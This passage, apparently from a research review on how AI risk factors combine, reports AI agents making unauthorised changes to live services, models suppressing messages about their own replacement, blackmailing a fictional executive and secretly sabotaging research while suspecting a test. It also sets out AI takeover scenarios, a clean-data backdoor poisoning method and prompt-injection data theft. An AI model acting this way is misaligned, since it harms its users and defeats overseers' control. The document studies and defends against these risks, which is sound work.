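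One objection is that intelligent beings would foresee this selection pressure and agree to counter it. They might, but they would have to agree while enough of them still cared, and a year is a long time for minds that think hundreds or thousands of times faster than ours. They would also have to police every competitor forever. Critics reply that the power to do this would be at least as dangerous as the problem, particularly in the hands of the people who would hold it today. They add that someone who saw a steam engine in 1712 could not have planned for aircraft and nuclear weapons, and would probably have made things worse by trying. That is a good reason to distrust detailed plans, but it doesn't show that the selection pressure is absent. AIs may also turn out to be well aligned without anyone having proved that they would be, in which case the argument doesn't apply.

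This seems to contradict the claim that speed and imperfect alignment are dangerous only together, but much of the conflict disappears once one specifies the time period. Suppose that with imperfect alignment, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a fast takeoff, all within the first ten years, and a steady 3% per year in a slow one. Suppose also that with good alignment, there is no chance of catastrophe at either speed.

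| Imperfect alignment | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 26% | 78% |
| Fast takeoff | 80% | 80% |

The fast takeoff adds 54 percentage points to the risk over ten years but only two over fifty years, and over the longer period imperfect alignment alone accounts for nearly all the risk. An assessor could correctly report a large interaction over ten years and almost none over fifty.

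The assumption that the hazard stays at 3% a year is doubtful. If people used the time to halve the yearly hazard every decade, the total risk in the slow takeoff would level off at about 46%. So a slow takeoff prevents some of the harm if safeguards improve, and otherwise only delays it.

### All three factors at once

Clarke and Martin sort seven well-known takeover scenarios by takeoff speed, by whether one AI system takes over or many do, and by how the systems are misaligned. The first two factors give four combinations.

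| | One system takes over | Many systems take over |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | "Brain in a box" | "Flash economy" |
| Slow | "Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage" | "What failure looks like" (two parts), "Another (outer) alignment failure story", "Production web" |

In the first scenario, a single AI becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's, and nobody can stop it. In "Flash economy", several systems become superintelligent within months, divide the Earth between them to avoid conflict, and gradually use up the resources that people need. In the slow-takeoff scenario with one winner, many AIs already work across the economy when one project gets far enough ahead to defeat the rest.

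The four slow scenarios with many systems differ mainly in alignment. In the mildest, the AIs pursue targets such as lower reported crime, and people lose control gradually but may survive. In the next, the AIs learn to make things look good by controlling what their overseers see. In "Production web", they maximise output. In the second part of "What failure looks like", training has given them unrelated goals such as avoiding shutdown, and they take over during a crisis. As alignment gets worse, takeover comes earlier and extinction becomes more likely.

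When alignment is poor, all four cells contain a catastrophe, but speed and number still affect how it happens. In the fast scenarios, an AI must be able to seize power from almost nothing, and competition between developers is hardly needed after its release. In the slow ones, the AIs can be weaker because people hand them power gradually, over several years, but companies must have a reason to keep deploying them after the first accidents. Clarke and Martin usually attribute this to strong competitive pressure.

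These scenarios suggest at least two minimal dangerous sets. One consists of poor alignment, a sudden jump in ability and an AI that can take over from a weak position. The other consists of alignment that developers can patch only up to a point, a gradual handover of power and strong competition. An assessor has to consider takeoff speed before judging the importance of competition, which is essential to the second set but nearly irrelevant to the first.

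People disagree about whether competition could ever be that strong. If AI is like nuclear weapons, the danger should be obvious enough for governments to hold back. If it is like fossil fuels, the benefits are immediate, the harms fall on others, and warnings may have little effect for decades. The fossil fuel comparison seems closer in scenarios where early failures are small and profits are large, while the nuclear weapons comparison seems closer in scenarios that begin with serious accidents.

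### Does speed decide the number?

In the table of scenarios, speed and number vary freely, but in reality one may affect the other. A common view is that a fast takeoff produces a single winner. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini examine this with a model of two AGIs, in which the second starts its takeoff a time L after the first. The first needs a time A to prepare an attack, and the second a time D to prepare a defence. Both take equally long to go through takeoff itself. The first AGI wins outright if

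A < L + D

The length of the takeoff cancels out because it delays both AGIs equally. If the first AGI needs 30 days to plan its attack (A), the second needs 10 days to prepare its defence (D), and the second project starts 15 days after the first (L), the defence is ready after 25 days and the second AGI survives. If AI makes planning twice as fast but the lag stays at 15 days, A falls to 15 days and L + D to 20, so the first AGI wins. If the lag also halves, L + D falls to 12.5 days and the second AGI survives.

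So it matters whether progress speeds up everything or only some things. Clarke and Martin make the same point about technological leads. If AI research goes a hundred times faster while rivals copy it at the old pace, a one-year lead is like a century's lead today. If everything speeds up equally, a one-year lead is as hard to get as a century's lead is now. They expect something in between, because sharing and copying depend on human institutions that won't speed up as much as research. That makes a single winner more likely in a fast takeoff, though nobody can estimate by how much.

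Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also let the AGIs decide whether to attack. The first AGI usually attacks, unless failure would do it serious harm, for example because others would refuse to trade with it. If neither AGI knows who is ahead, both have more reason to defend. From this they derive ways of keeping several systems in existence, such as making failed attacks more harmful to the attacker. The case for these measures depends on their preference for several systems, and they say that a reader who prefers one should reverse all their recommendations. The model also leaves out bargaining. If AGIs can make agreements that they literally cannot break, several systems might act as one.

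### Three dangers from one race

Rendall and colleagues consider the factors together in the rivalry between the United States and China. They argue that a race to AGI creates three dangers: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of AI altogether. Unlike the first two, which are familiar from earlier arms races, the third is new, and they think an analysis that ignores it is drastically incomplete.

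A race could lead to war by several routes. It speeds up the automation of weapons, which leaves less time to think in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two states may both believe they would win. A state that saw its rival's AI starting to improve itself rapidly might attack before it was too late. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where the United States and China could already go to war.

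The same race makes alignment more difficult. It leaves safety research with less time, less money and fewer people. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. Since developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide for everybody. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. In the race models, this attitude corresponds to enmity close to 1.

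Most of this describes a common cause rather than an interaction. A race raises the chance of three separate harms, whose risks could simply add up, though the harms partly exclude each other: if a country loses control of its superintelligence, neither it nor its rival has won. A common cause is enough to justify avoiding a race, because one policy that reduces three risks is worth more than an assessment of any single risk would suggest.

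Rendall and colleagues do describe one condition, though, that pushes two of the dangers in opposite directions. Many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. That makes them careless about losing control, but it also makes a preventive war less likely, because few governments would attack a nuclear power over something they don't believe in. Persuading them that superintelligence is real could therefore improve alignment but make war more likely, particularly if they already distrust each other. Someone who assessed only loss of control would miss the increased risk of war.

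The main counter-argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that the United States should race for the sake of safety. With a healthy lead, it could use part of that lead for alignment work, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this works only if China doesn't strike first, if it then gives in without unacceptable losses, and if Washington really does use its lead for safety, which they see little sign of. They also doubt that China is racing at all, and worry that talk of a race could start one.

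Their case has gaps, several of which they admit. They grant that AI could make arms control easier to verify and crisis decisions more rational, and that attacking a nuclear-armed rival's data centres is hard to imagine under most circumstances. They don't estimate how much racing adds to any of the three dangers, so a reader can't tell whether the combined risk is much larger than the largest single danger.

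### What the stories leave out

A scenario can show how a combination of conditions could lead to disaster. This is useful because an assessor who has never thought of obedient AI with many owners won't put it in a table. But a scenario can't show how likely the combination is. Herd's argument has four steps, and if each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, there would be a 41% chance of all four happening. A longer, more detailed story usually feels more convincing, although every detail that has to be true makes it less probable.

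Scenarios also come from a biased sample. Clarke and Martin collected takeover stories, so each of their seven ends with AIs in control and pursuing goals that people don't want. Without scenarios that have good alignment, nobody can compare risks to work out how much takeoff speed or the number of developers contributes.

Clarke and Martin cite a survey in which researchers in AI safety and governance divided the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI among several scenarios. The researchers assigned about half of it to three of the best-known takeover scenarios and 26% to war and misuse, which could happen even if AI systems were perfectly aligned. Herd's argument is mostly about war and misuse.

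There are some exceptions. Astral Codex Ten begins its list of scenarios for a fast, continuous takeoff with a good ending. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that people have explored worlds with many AI systems too little, given how likely and desirable those worlds are. In their follow-up, Clarke and Martin start from conditions instead of endings, and ask what would happen if one or more of them changed. One result is a war between military AIs that each represent their own side's goals well but misjudge each other and their chances of winning.

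Herd wrote that he had yet to find a detailed argument that addressed such scenarios and reached the opposite conclusion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decade in which a dozen governments own powerful AI and none of them attacks is a dull story that few people would write or share. Writers can skip the combinations of factors in which nothing happens, which a factorial experiment would have to run.

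## Experiments on language models that vary several conditions at once

Researchers can run a language model thousands of times and change its instructions, tools or training data between runs. This lets them observe every combination of conditions, including the uneventful ones that scenario writers leave out. They can't rerun the world in the same way to compare a fast takeoff with a slow one.

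### What separate tests cannot detect

Suppose a laboratory tests a model under neither condition, under condition A alone, and under condition B alone. It learns three of the four terms in the interaction formula: p₀₀, p₁₀ and p₀₁. The fourth, p₁₁, which covers both conditions together, could still be anything from 0% to 100%, and repeating the first three tests won't narrow it down.

Explaining a failure by removing one condition at a time has a similar problem. In the first experiment below, the failure rate is 55% with both conditions present. Removing one condition lowers it by 55 percentage points and removing the other lowers it by 46, so the two reductions add up to more than the original rate.

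A factorial experiment on two conditions, A and B, runs all four combinations (neither, A only, B only and both), so each run helps estimate both effects. With 400 runs spread evenly, the experimenter can compare 200 runs with A to 200 without it, and use the same 400 runs for an equally large comparison for B. The interaction between A and B is harder to estimate precisely than either effect, so it needs more runs.

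### Missing rules and available tools

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task step by step with software tools. On a long task, its history eventually outgrows the amount of text the model can read, so the surrounding software replaces old messages with a summary. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, studied what happens when the summary keeps the task but omits the limits on what the agent may do. They varied three conditions:

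- Pressure: the agent faces a deadline, a storage limit or something similar.
- Missing rules: the summary omits the limits, although they still apply.
- Opportunity: partway through, the agent gains access to an action that would break the limits. A permitted way to finish the task remains open.

Ying and colleagues tested five models in six simulated workplaces. They ran each model five times in each workplace under each of the eight combinations of conditions, for 1,200 runs in total. They counted a loss of control only when an agent changed something without authorisation. The next table averages the results over the pressure condition.

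| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rules missing | 0% | 55.0% |

The interaction is 55.0 − 9.3 − 0 + 0 = 45.7 percentage points, close to the jointly required pattern. But the left column is zero by definition, because no agent can take an action that isn't available. What the experiment really measured is the difference between the two rates on the right. (A company that has never given its agents access to payments is in the left column too, and their clean record doesn't show whether they would respect a spending limit.)

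An agent without the rules may be uninformed rather than disobedient. In one case, the summary told the agent to restore a failing service and mentioned an earlier version it could return to, but left out that a manager had to approve the change. The agent went ahead without approval, as an employee with the same notes might have. The result is therefore weak evidence about the models' motives, but an unauthorised change to a live service does the same damage whether or not the agent knew the rule.

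Pressure raised the overall failure rate only from 14.5% to 17.7%, but the increase was uneven across conditions. Pressure had no effect when no forbidden action was available. When one was available, pressure added about one percentage point if the agent had the rules and about eleven if it didn't. Each of these rates comes from 150 runs, so the difference between one point and eleven could still be chance, and in one of the five models pressure slightly reduced failures.

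Ying and colleagues then tested agents in ten new workplaces, always with pressure and a forbidden action available. Agents broke the rules in 62% of runs that omitted them and in none of the 250 runs that included them. In the four workplaces with the most violations, agents given a summary of the history broke the rules in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when it included them, so shortening the history was harmless in itself. An operator can prevent these failures by keeping the rules in the summary or by withholding the tool needed for the forbidden action.

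Developers increasingly use language models as judges to label other models' behaviour for training. In a second experiment, reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave judges transcripts in which a model had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with tasks such as mass surveillance. The judges had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers varied both what the judges were told about the use of the labels and how strictly the judges' instructions defined compliance. No cell in this design is zero by definition.

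Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls when the prompt used a loose definition and stated that developers would train future models not to behave like those labelled non-compliant. The error rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt stated instead that developers would discourage the behaviour labelled compliant, and to 6.7% when the original consequence was paired with a strict definition. Changing the consequence therefore lowered the error rate by 69 points under the loose definition but could have lowered it by at most 7 under the strict one, which is an interaction of at least 62 points.

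Under the strict definition, however, this judge returned no valid label in 75.6% of calls, usually because it declined to give one. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time under the same definition. Whether a stricter definition produces correct labels or missing ones therefore depends on the judge model, which makes the model a third factor.

### Clean data that completes a backdoor

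A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one by poisoning some of the examples used for fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller dataset. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where clean examples strengthen the poison's effect, although one would expect them to dilute it.

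In the main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had found that such lists can still pass a habit to another copy of the same model. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered Michael in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists, written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

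Longer training does not explain the change. When the model trained on the same poisoned lists alone for as many steps as it had on the full mixture, it produced no German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it produced at most 4% German.

Clarke and colleagues also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. German answers rose from 0% with no poison to 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all of them were. The worst case was an intermediate share, as with alignment that developers can patch only up to a point.

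The effect appeared in several other settings.

| What the model learned | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| To answer in German, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| To answer in German, Gemma-3-4b-it | 0% | 98.7% |
| To write like someone from the 19th century, Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| To give misaligned answers, Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| To misread marked digits as 7, small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

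In the third row, the poison was 600 answers that used outdated bird names from an 1838 book. The clean data used names still current today from the same book. No other model wrote these answers, so the effect doesn't depend on one model passing hidden traits to another.

The fourth row matters most for safety. Its poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for grading its work, under a prompt that told it to care only about passing. Developers use such prompts to tie bad behaviour to an explicit request, so that it won't appear elsewhere. Before training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4.3% of the time under that prompt. After training on only the poisoned examples, it did so 6.7% of the time. When Clarke and colleagues replaced 80% of those examples with clean ones, the rate was 15.7%, although the model saw about 194 poisoned examples instead of 970.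 Under a normal assistant prompt, the rate stayed near 4%. The increase under the grading prompt is much smaller than the increases in the other rows, and each rate comes from the point in training where misalignment under that prompt was highest.

In the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the minimal dangerous set that produced the habit was enough poisoned data, a trigger and clean data similar to the poison. When the researchers removed the names that served as the trigger, the habit disappeared in all nine settings they tried. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the habit. Replacing all of the clean lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate of the habit back to 0%.

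Larger amounts of poisoned data were sufficient without any clean data. Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and reached 74% in one run with 100,000. The pattern changes with the amount of exposure, as it did for smoking and asbestos. Someone who tested only the large amounts would have concluded that clean data was unnecessary.

### Why clean examples strengthen the poison

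Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression that predicts the trait from the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael).

1. Every poisoned example contains both features, so the poisoned data can't show which one goes with the trait.
2. Training favours small changes to the model. The task takes up most of the prompt and the trigger is one word, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change.
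3. The researchers test the model on ordinary questions that contain the trigger but not the task. A trait linked to the task doesn't appear.
4. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which breaks that link.
5. The only remaining way to fit the poisoned examples is to link the trait to the trigger. The trait now appears whenever Michael asks a question.

In the formula, L is the share of the trait that shows up in the test:

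L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The preference for small changes has the same effect as adding *a* examples of the task without the trait and *c* examples of the trigger without the trait. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples and *q* = 1, *L* is 3% without clean data, 63% with 5,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000.

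L is large only when each fraction in the formula is small. Adding poison shrinks only the first fraction, and adding clean data shrinks only the second, so neither can replace the other. Two ordinary features of training are therefore enough to make both poison and clean data necessary.

The formula has limits, some of which Clarke and colleagues point out. With these values, L can't exceed about 3% without clean data, however much poison there is, yet Gemma learned the habit from poison alone. If the clean and poisoned tasks are identical, the formula also predicts a peak near 50% poison, but the experiment found it at 30%. The predicted peak would move toward 30% if the tasks were less similar.

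Screening each dataset separately can therefore fail completely for a developer who buys data from several suppliers. A model trained on only the poisoned lists or only the clean lists passes the test. Reading the data wouldn't help, because no list contains any German. The developer would have to train on the mixture and then test the model with the trigger, which perhaps only the attacker knows. Clarke and colleagues suggest that, before mixing the datasets, developers remove features that reveal where examples came from, but they haven't tested this.

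Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, weaken it or make no difference. Clarke and colleagues cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor regardless of the amount of clean data, and another study in which drawing a quarter of the data from a clean source nearly eliminated the transmitted habit.

### Effects that add up in log-odds

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a much larger experiment. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 factors in 11 simulated environments and collected 628,653 runs from 23 language models. In one environment, a model sorts messages for a chief executive and could suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. The factors included whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with the company's, whether someone planned to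 replace the model, and the date. The researchers set each factor randomly and independently, and measured how often models did things their users would not have approved of.

Their main statistical model adds effects in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so each factor multiplies the odds. It has no interaction terms. The next table shows the resulting percentages for two factors that each double the odds.

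| Neither factor | One factor | Both factors | Both, if points added | Additive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 3.0% | +0.9 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 46.7% | +3.3 |
| 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% | −3.3 |

The same "no interaction" model therefore implies a positive, zero or negative interaction on the additive scale, depending on the starting rate. This matters here because the average misbehaviour rate ranged from 5% in some environments to 51% in another.

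Järviniemi and colleagues assumed that effects add in log-odds. In one exploratory test, described in their appendix, they checked whether the success of a forbidden action had more influence on models' behavior when the models had a stated goal, no review of their work, or particular instructions about how to reason. They found nothing significant and did not test further. They expected interactions to be uncertain, to average out across models and environments, and to be smaller than the main effects.

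The first reason is sound. Testing whether success matters less to a model without a goal requires runs with no goal and an action that would fail. By the design's proportions, these are 1.65% of the total, or about 40 runs for each pairing of model and environment. The second reason is less reassuring, because a reversal would produce effects that average out. The third is a guess that a fuller analysis of the same data could have checked.

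Another result suggests that the factors were not fully separable. In a selection of language models and environments, an expanded version of the additive model explained on average only about half of the predictable variation in behaviour. Interactions between the factors could account for some of the rest, but so could details of the environments that the expanded model left out.

Goal conflict had an especially large effect on recent Claude models, but the size of the effect depended on the situation. Much of it came from one environment, where a manager asks the model to email a colleague opposing a purchase. Without a goal conflict, these models almost always sent the email. With one, they often asked the manager to confirm instead of sending it, which may be reasonable caution. When the researchers dropped this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal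 conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

Goal conflict and the threat of replacement were also the two main conditions in earlier experiments by Lynch and his colleagues, where models blackmailed a fictional executive. Järviniemi and colleagues report that each condition increases misbehaviour, in agreement with those experiments. An additive model can't show whether the effect of one condition depends on the other. If a threat mattered only when goals conflicted, the additive model would still estimate a single effect for it, averaged over runs with and without a conflict. That average would mostly reflect the runs with a conflict, which made up 75% of the runs in Järviniemi and colleagues' experiment.

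### Goals against harms

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested the additive assumption on one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harmful actions to make 252 dilemmas, in which the model had to either take the harmful action or lose the goal.

The researchers first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms was more severe. They used many such comparisons to build a scale of importance for goals and a scale of severity for harms. They then predicted the log-odds of the model choosing harm in each dilemma by adding a term for the goal's importance and subtracting one for the harm's severity. This formula explained 56% of the variation in held-out dilemmas, compared with 23% for goals alone and 30% for harms alone. Allowing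 for an interaction or for different categories of harm raised the figure only to 59%.

This is good evidence that the two factors are roughly but not perfectly separable in log-odds. When Jaipersaud and Creager estimated a separate effect for every goal and every harm, an additive model explained 81% of the variation, and including an interaction raised this to 89%. The interaction explained about two-fifths of the variation that this additive model had missed.

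Two factors that add separately to the log-odds of harm can still combine to raise its probability by much more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the log-odds start at −6, and a more important goal and a milder harm each add 4. The chance of harm is 0.2% with neither change, 12% with either one alone and 88% with both. The increase from both together is 64 percentage points larger than the sum of the separate increases, which is close to the pattern where harm occurs only when both factors are present. An agent's failure rate can therefore stay low through several separate tests and then jump when their conditions coincide, even if no condition changes another's effect on the log-odds.

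The way Jaipersaud and Creager presented a dilemma also affected the rate of harm. Setting 94 of the dilemmas in fictional workplaces lowered the log-odds of harm by about 7.5, regardless of their starting value. Asking the model to act through a tool instead of describing its next step raised the rate of harm from 48% to 74%.

In a simulated mailbox, harm occurred in 45% of runs when the prompt stated the dilemma outright, 25% when the model had to work out which action would save its goal, and 2.8% when it also had to find the relevant emails. In 84% of the last group of runs, the model neither did the harm nor gave up the goal, often because it never reached that choice rather than because it had become more scrupulous. About one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm, so a more capable model that always reached a decision and chose in the same proportions would do harm in about 17%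 of runs. Because a model must both find the information and choose the harm, a low rate in a weak model is little evidence of a low rate in a stronger one with the same preferences.

### The same instruction in two languages

The clearest claim of a reversal comes from *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, by the forensic psychiatrist Fukui (2026). In each simulation, ten agents played residents of an institution whose supervisor gradually introduced sexual coercion, exclusion and enforced silence. Fukui instructed between 0% and 100% of the agents to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people, and ran 15 simulations for each combination of share and language (English or Japanese).

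The outcome was an index of group misbehaviour that rises with sexual content and private asides and falls with protective statements. Fukui treats private asides as a sign of withdrawal.

| | No agents instructed | All agents instructed |
|---|---|---|
| English | +1.27 | −1.22 |
| Japanese | −0.52 | +1.00 |

The instruction improved the group's score by about 1.8 standard deviations in English but worsened it by about 0.8 in Japanese. In both languages, the scores for intermediate shares of instructed agents fell in order between the extremes. A developer who tested only in English would have concluded that instructing more agents always improves the score.

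Fukui attributes the difference to the kind of protection the agents offered. In Japanese, about 89% of protective statements appealed to group harmony, with or without the instruction, compared with 41% in English. Many of the other English statements defended a particular person or tried to change the procedure. An appeal for everyone to support each other may do nothing to stop the coercion.

This explanation is plausible, but the reversal depends heavily on the index. Instructed Japanese agents made more protective statements than uninstructed ones, which lowers their score. When the supervisor imposed silence, 74% of the instructed agents refused, compared with 52% of the uninstructed ones. By that measure, the instruction also helped in Japanese. Fukui counters that these refusals were collective and did not confront anyone, but deciding whether a collective refusal is a failure requires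 a judgement about group behaviour that can't be made from the keyword counts behind the index.

The evidence is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Fukui describes all four studies as preregistered, meaning the plan was public before the data came in, but the methods section says this one was exploratory. The Japanese result is only moderately strong (p = 0.038). One passage says the safety instruction stayed in English in every simulation, but another says it was translated. If it stayed in English, the Japanese agents had a prompt in two languages, which might itself have changed their behaviour.

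Fukui's later studies narrow the claim. Eight of 16 languages showed the expected benefit, while the other eight showed no effect or a harmful one. All three model families compared showed the benefit in English, but not all showed the harm in Japanese. If the reversal from benefit to harm is real, it depends on the model as well as the language.

The British data contain a less dramatic reversal. Adding irrelevant material to an environment made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's misbehave less, and had almost no effect on Google's. Averaging the results across developers would have hidden these differences.

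### Tuned scenarios

Modern language models rarely misbehave in ordinary simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehavior in the first versions of their environments and had to modify them until some appeared. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for striking failures, and they warn that details of their scenarios often suited the models they were working with.

Tuning a scenario until a model misbehaves can create a false effect. Suppose researchers tune a scenario that includes a threat to the model, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because they chose a version that happened to work with the threat in it. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this problem for single factors, but it affects interactions too. If researchers tune a scenario only with both conditions present, and this inflates the misbehaviour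 rate for that combination by ten points, it also inflates the estimated interaction by ten points. Both conditions will then seem to be required, even though they may not be.

Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each modification on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. That should protect comparisons between conditions, but it doesn't make the environments typical of real use.

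Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated research project in 11 of the 20 runs that Lynch and colleagues counted, and its output mentioned in 12 of the 20 that it might be in an evaluation. It sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and 4 of the other 8, which is too few runs to tell whether the suspicion mattered. It could matter, because in the British experiment a goal conflict or a threat of replacement also changed the odds that recent Claude models would suspect a test, by a factor of up to about two. An experimenter who adds a goal conflict may therefore be changing two conditions at once, the conflict and the model's suspicion of a test.

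Several of the models were small or old. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned language models with four and eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have, and Jaipersaud and Creager used a single model from an older generation. Results can also become outdated, and Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since made substantial progress against the blackmail they reported in 2025.

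The larger problem is that the factors in these experiments differ from those in threat models. Pham and colleagues varied the number of competitors in a race game for language models, but those competitors were players in a game with five or more short rounds.

Experiments can still measure individual steps of a threat model. One part of alignment quality is whether an agent remembers its limits on a long task. Companies decide which tools the agent can use, and competition might lead them to grant more tools and check summaries less carefully. Ying and colleagues' experiment can help estimate how much harm that combination would do, but not how strongly competition would push companies towards it.

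## AI agents whose parts are safe alone but not together

An AI assistant might read its owner's email, look things up on the web and send replies. Each function is useful and fairly safe by itself, but together they can let a stranger steal the owner's files by sending a single email. Security researchers have repeatedly demonstrated this kind of theft on products that people use, rather than in simulated workplaces.

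### Three ingredients of data theft

The software developer Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), gave the combination its name. The trifecta consists of:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data to the attacker.

The danger arises because a language model receives its owner's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, and can't reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from anyone else's. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a page or an email, a trick that Willison named prompt injection. The agent may then collect the private data and send it to the attacker, using only the permissions its owner gave it.

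Removing any one of the three elements stops the theft. Without untrusted content, the attacker's instruction never reaches the agent. If the agent has no access to private data, it may obey the instruction, but there is nothing to steal. If it can't communicate with the outside, it may obey and collect the data, but the attacker never receives it. An audit that tested every pair of elements, but never all three together, would therefore find no theft.

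A single tool can give an agent more than one of the three elements, so counting its tools doesn't show how many elements it has. An email tool supplies both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can write to the inbox. Willison describes a tool for the code-hosting site GitHub that supplied all three. He worries most about users who connect tools from different makers, because no maker is then responsible for the combination.

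Willison's 2025 post lists 17 affected products, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, and he was still adding cases in July 2026. The makers fixed almost all of the original 17 promptly, usually by closing the outward route, which an agent can often do without. But it is hard to be sure that a route is closed. In several later cases, the designers believed they had removed one of the three elements by restricting the agent to approved addresses, but researchers found an approved address that an attacker could use.

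### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

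Property C is broader than the third element of the trifecta because it also includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. This lets the rule cover harms other than theft, but makes it harder for every pair of properties to be safe. Meta's post says an injected instruction will have "no meaningful impact" on an agent with A and C but not B. Willison objected in November 2025 that untrusted input plus the power to change things is harmful even without B.

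One of Meta's own examples supports him. It is a research assistant that browses the web, fills in forms and sends requests to any address. Meta would make it safe mainly by keeping private data away from it. An attacker who took control of the assistant could still make it post spam or overload a website, which would harm people other than the assistant's owner.

Meta could reply that any system worth damaging counts as sensitive, so an agent that can damage one also has property B. This would save the rule, but developers would then have to consider whether each action could harm anyone, and the rule would no longer be a simple checklist.

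The disagreement is easier to follow if we write down a minimal dangerous set for each harm separately.

| Harm | Smallest set of properties that allows it |
|---|---|
| An outsider steals private data | Untrusted input, private data, outward communication |
| An outsider makes the agent damage or misuse something | Untrusted input, power to change things |
| An outsider makes the agent misinform its owner | Untrusted input |
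| The agent does damage by mistake | Power to change things |

Meta explicitly leaves the last two rows outside the rule, so the dispute is about the second row. If a developer believes that the smallest dangerous set has three properties when it really has two, they will approve an agent that lacks the third property even though the other two are enough to do harm. Listing a set that is too small is a less serious mistake, because it leads developers to ban some harmless agents but not to approve dangerous ones.

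The exception for supervised agents also has a weakness, because human approval may be a poor substitute for removing one of the agent's properties. Willison reports a test by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid software developers each received one clearly dangerous command to approve or refuse. Only 13.6% refused it, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of these commands.

In a separate test by an outside firm, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with the automatic reviewer on. Even if the attempts were independent, this strong result would be compatible with a success rate of about 0.4%. An attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison considers 99% protection a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. He prefers fixed limits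 on outgoing requests, such as those in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, because an attacker's prompt can't override these limits.

The rule also applies to one agent in one session. Suppose one agent reads untrusted web pages and private files (A and B), and passes its results to another that reads private files and sends messages (B and C). Both agents obey the rule, but together they have all three properties. If developers chose at random which property each agent lacked, two-thirds of pairs would have all three. A group of communicating agents is safe from data theft only if every member lacks the *same* property.

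### A proof with three capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents that are each unable to reach a forbidden capability can sometimes reach it together. In his framework, a capability is anything a system can do, and a list of rules says which capabilities produce others. The smallest example has three capabilities and one rule. We can fill it in like this:

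1. One agent can read confidential records (u₁).
2. Another agent can send messages outside the company (u₂).
3. Leaking the records (f) is forbidden, and the only rule says that u₁ and u₂ together produce f.

The first agent has only u₁ and the second has only u₂, so the rule doesn't apply to either one alone and neither gains anything new. When they pool their capabilities, the rule applies and they can leak the records.

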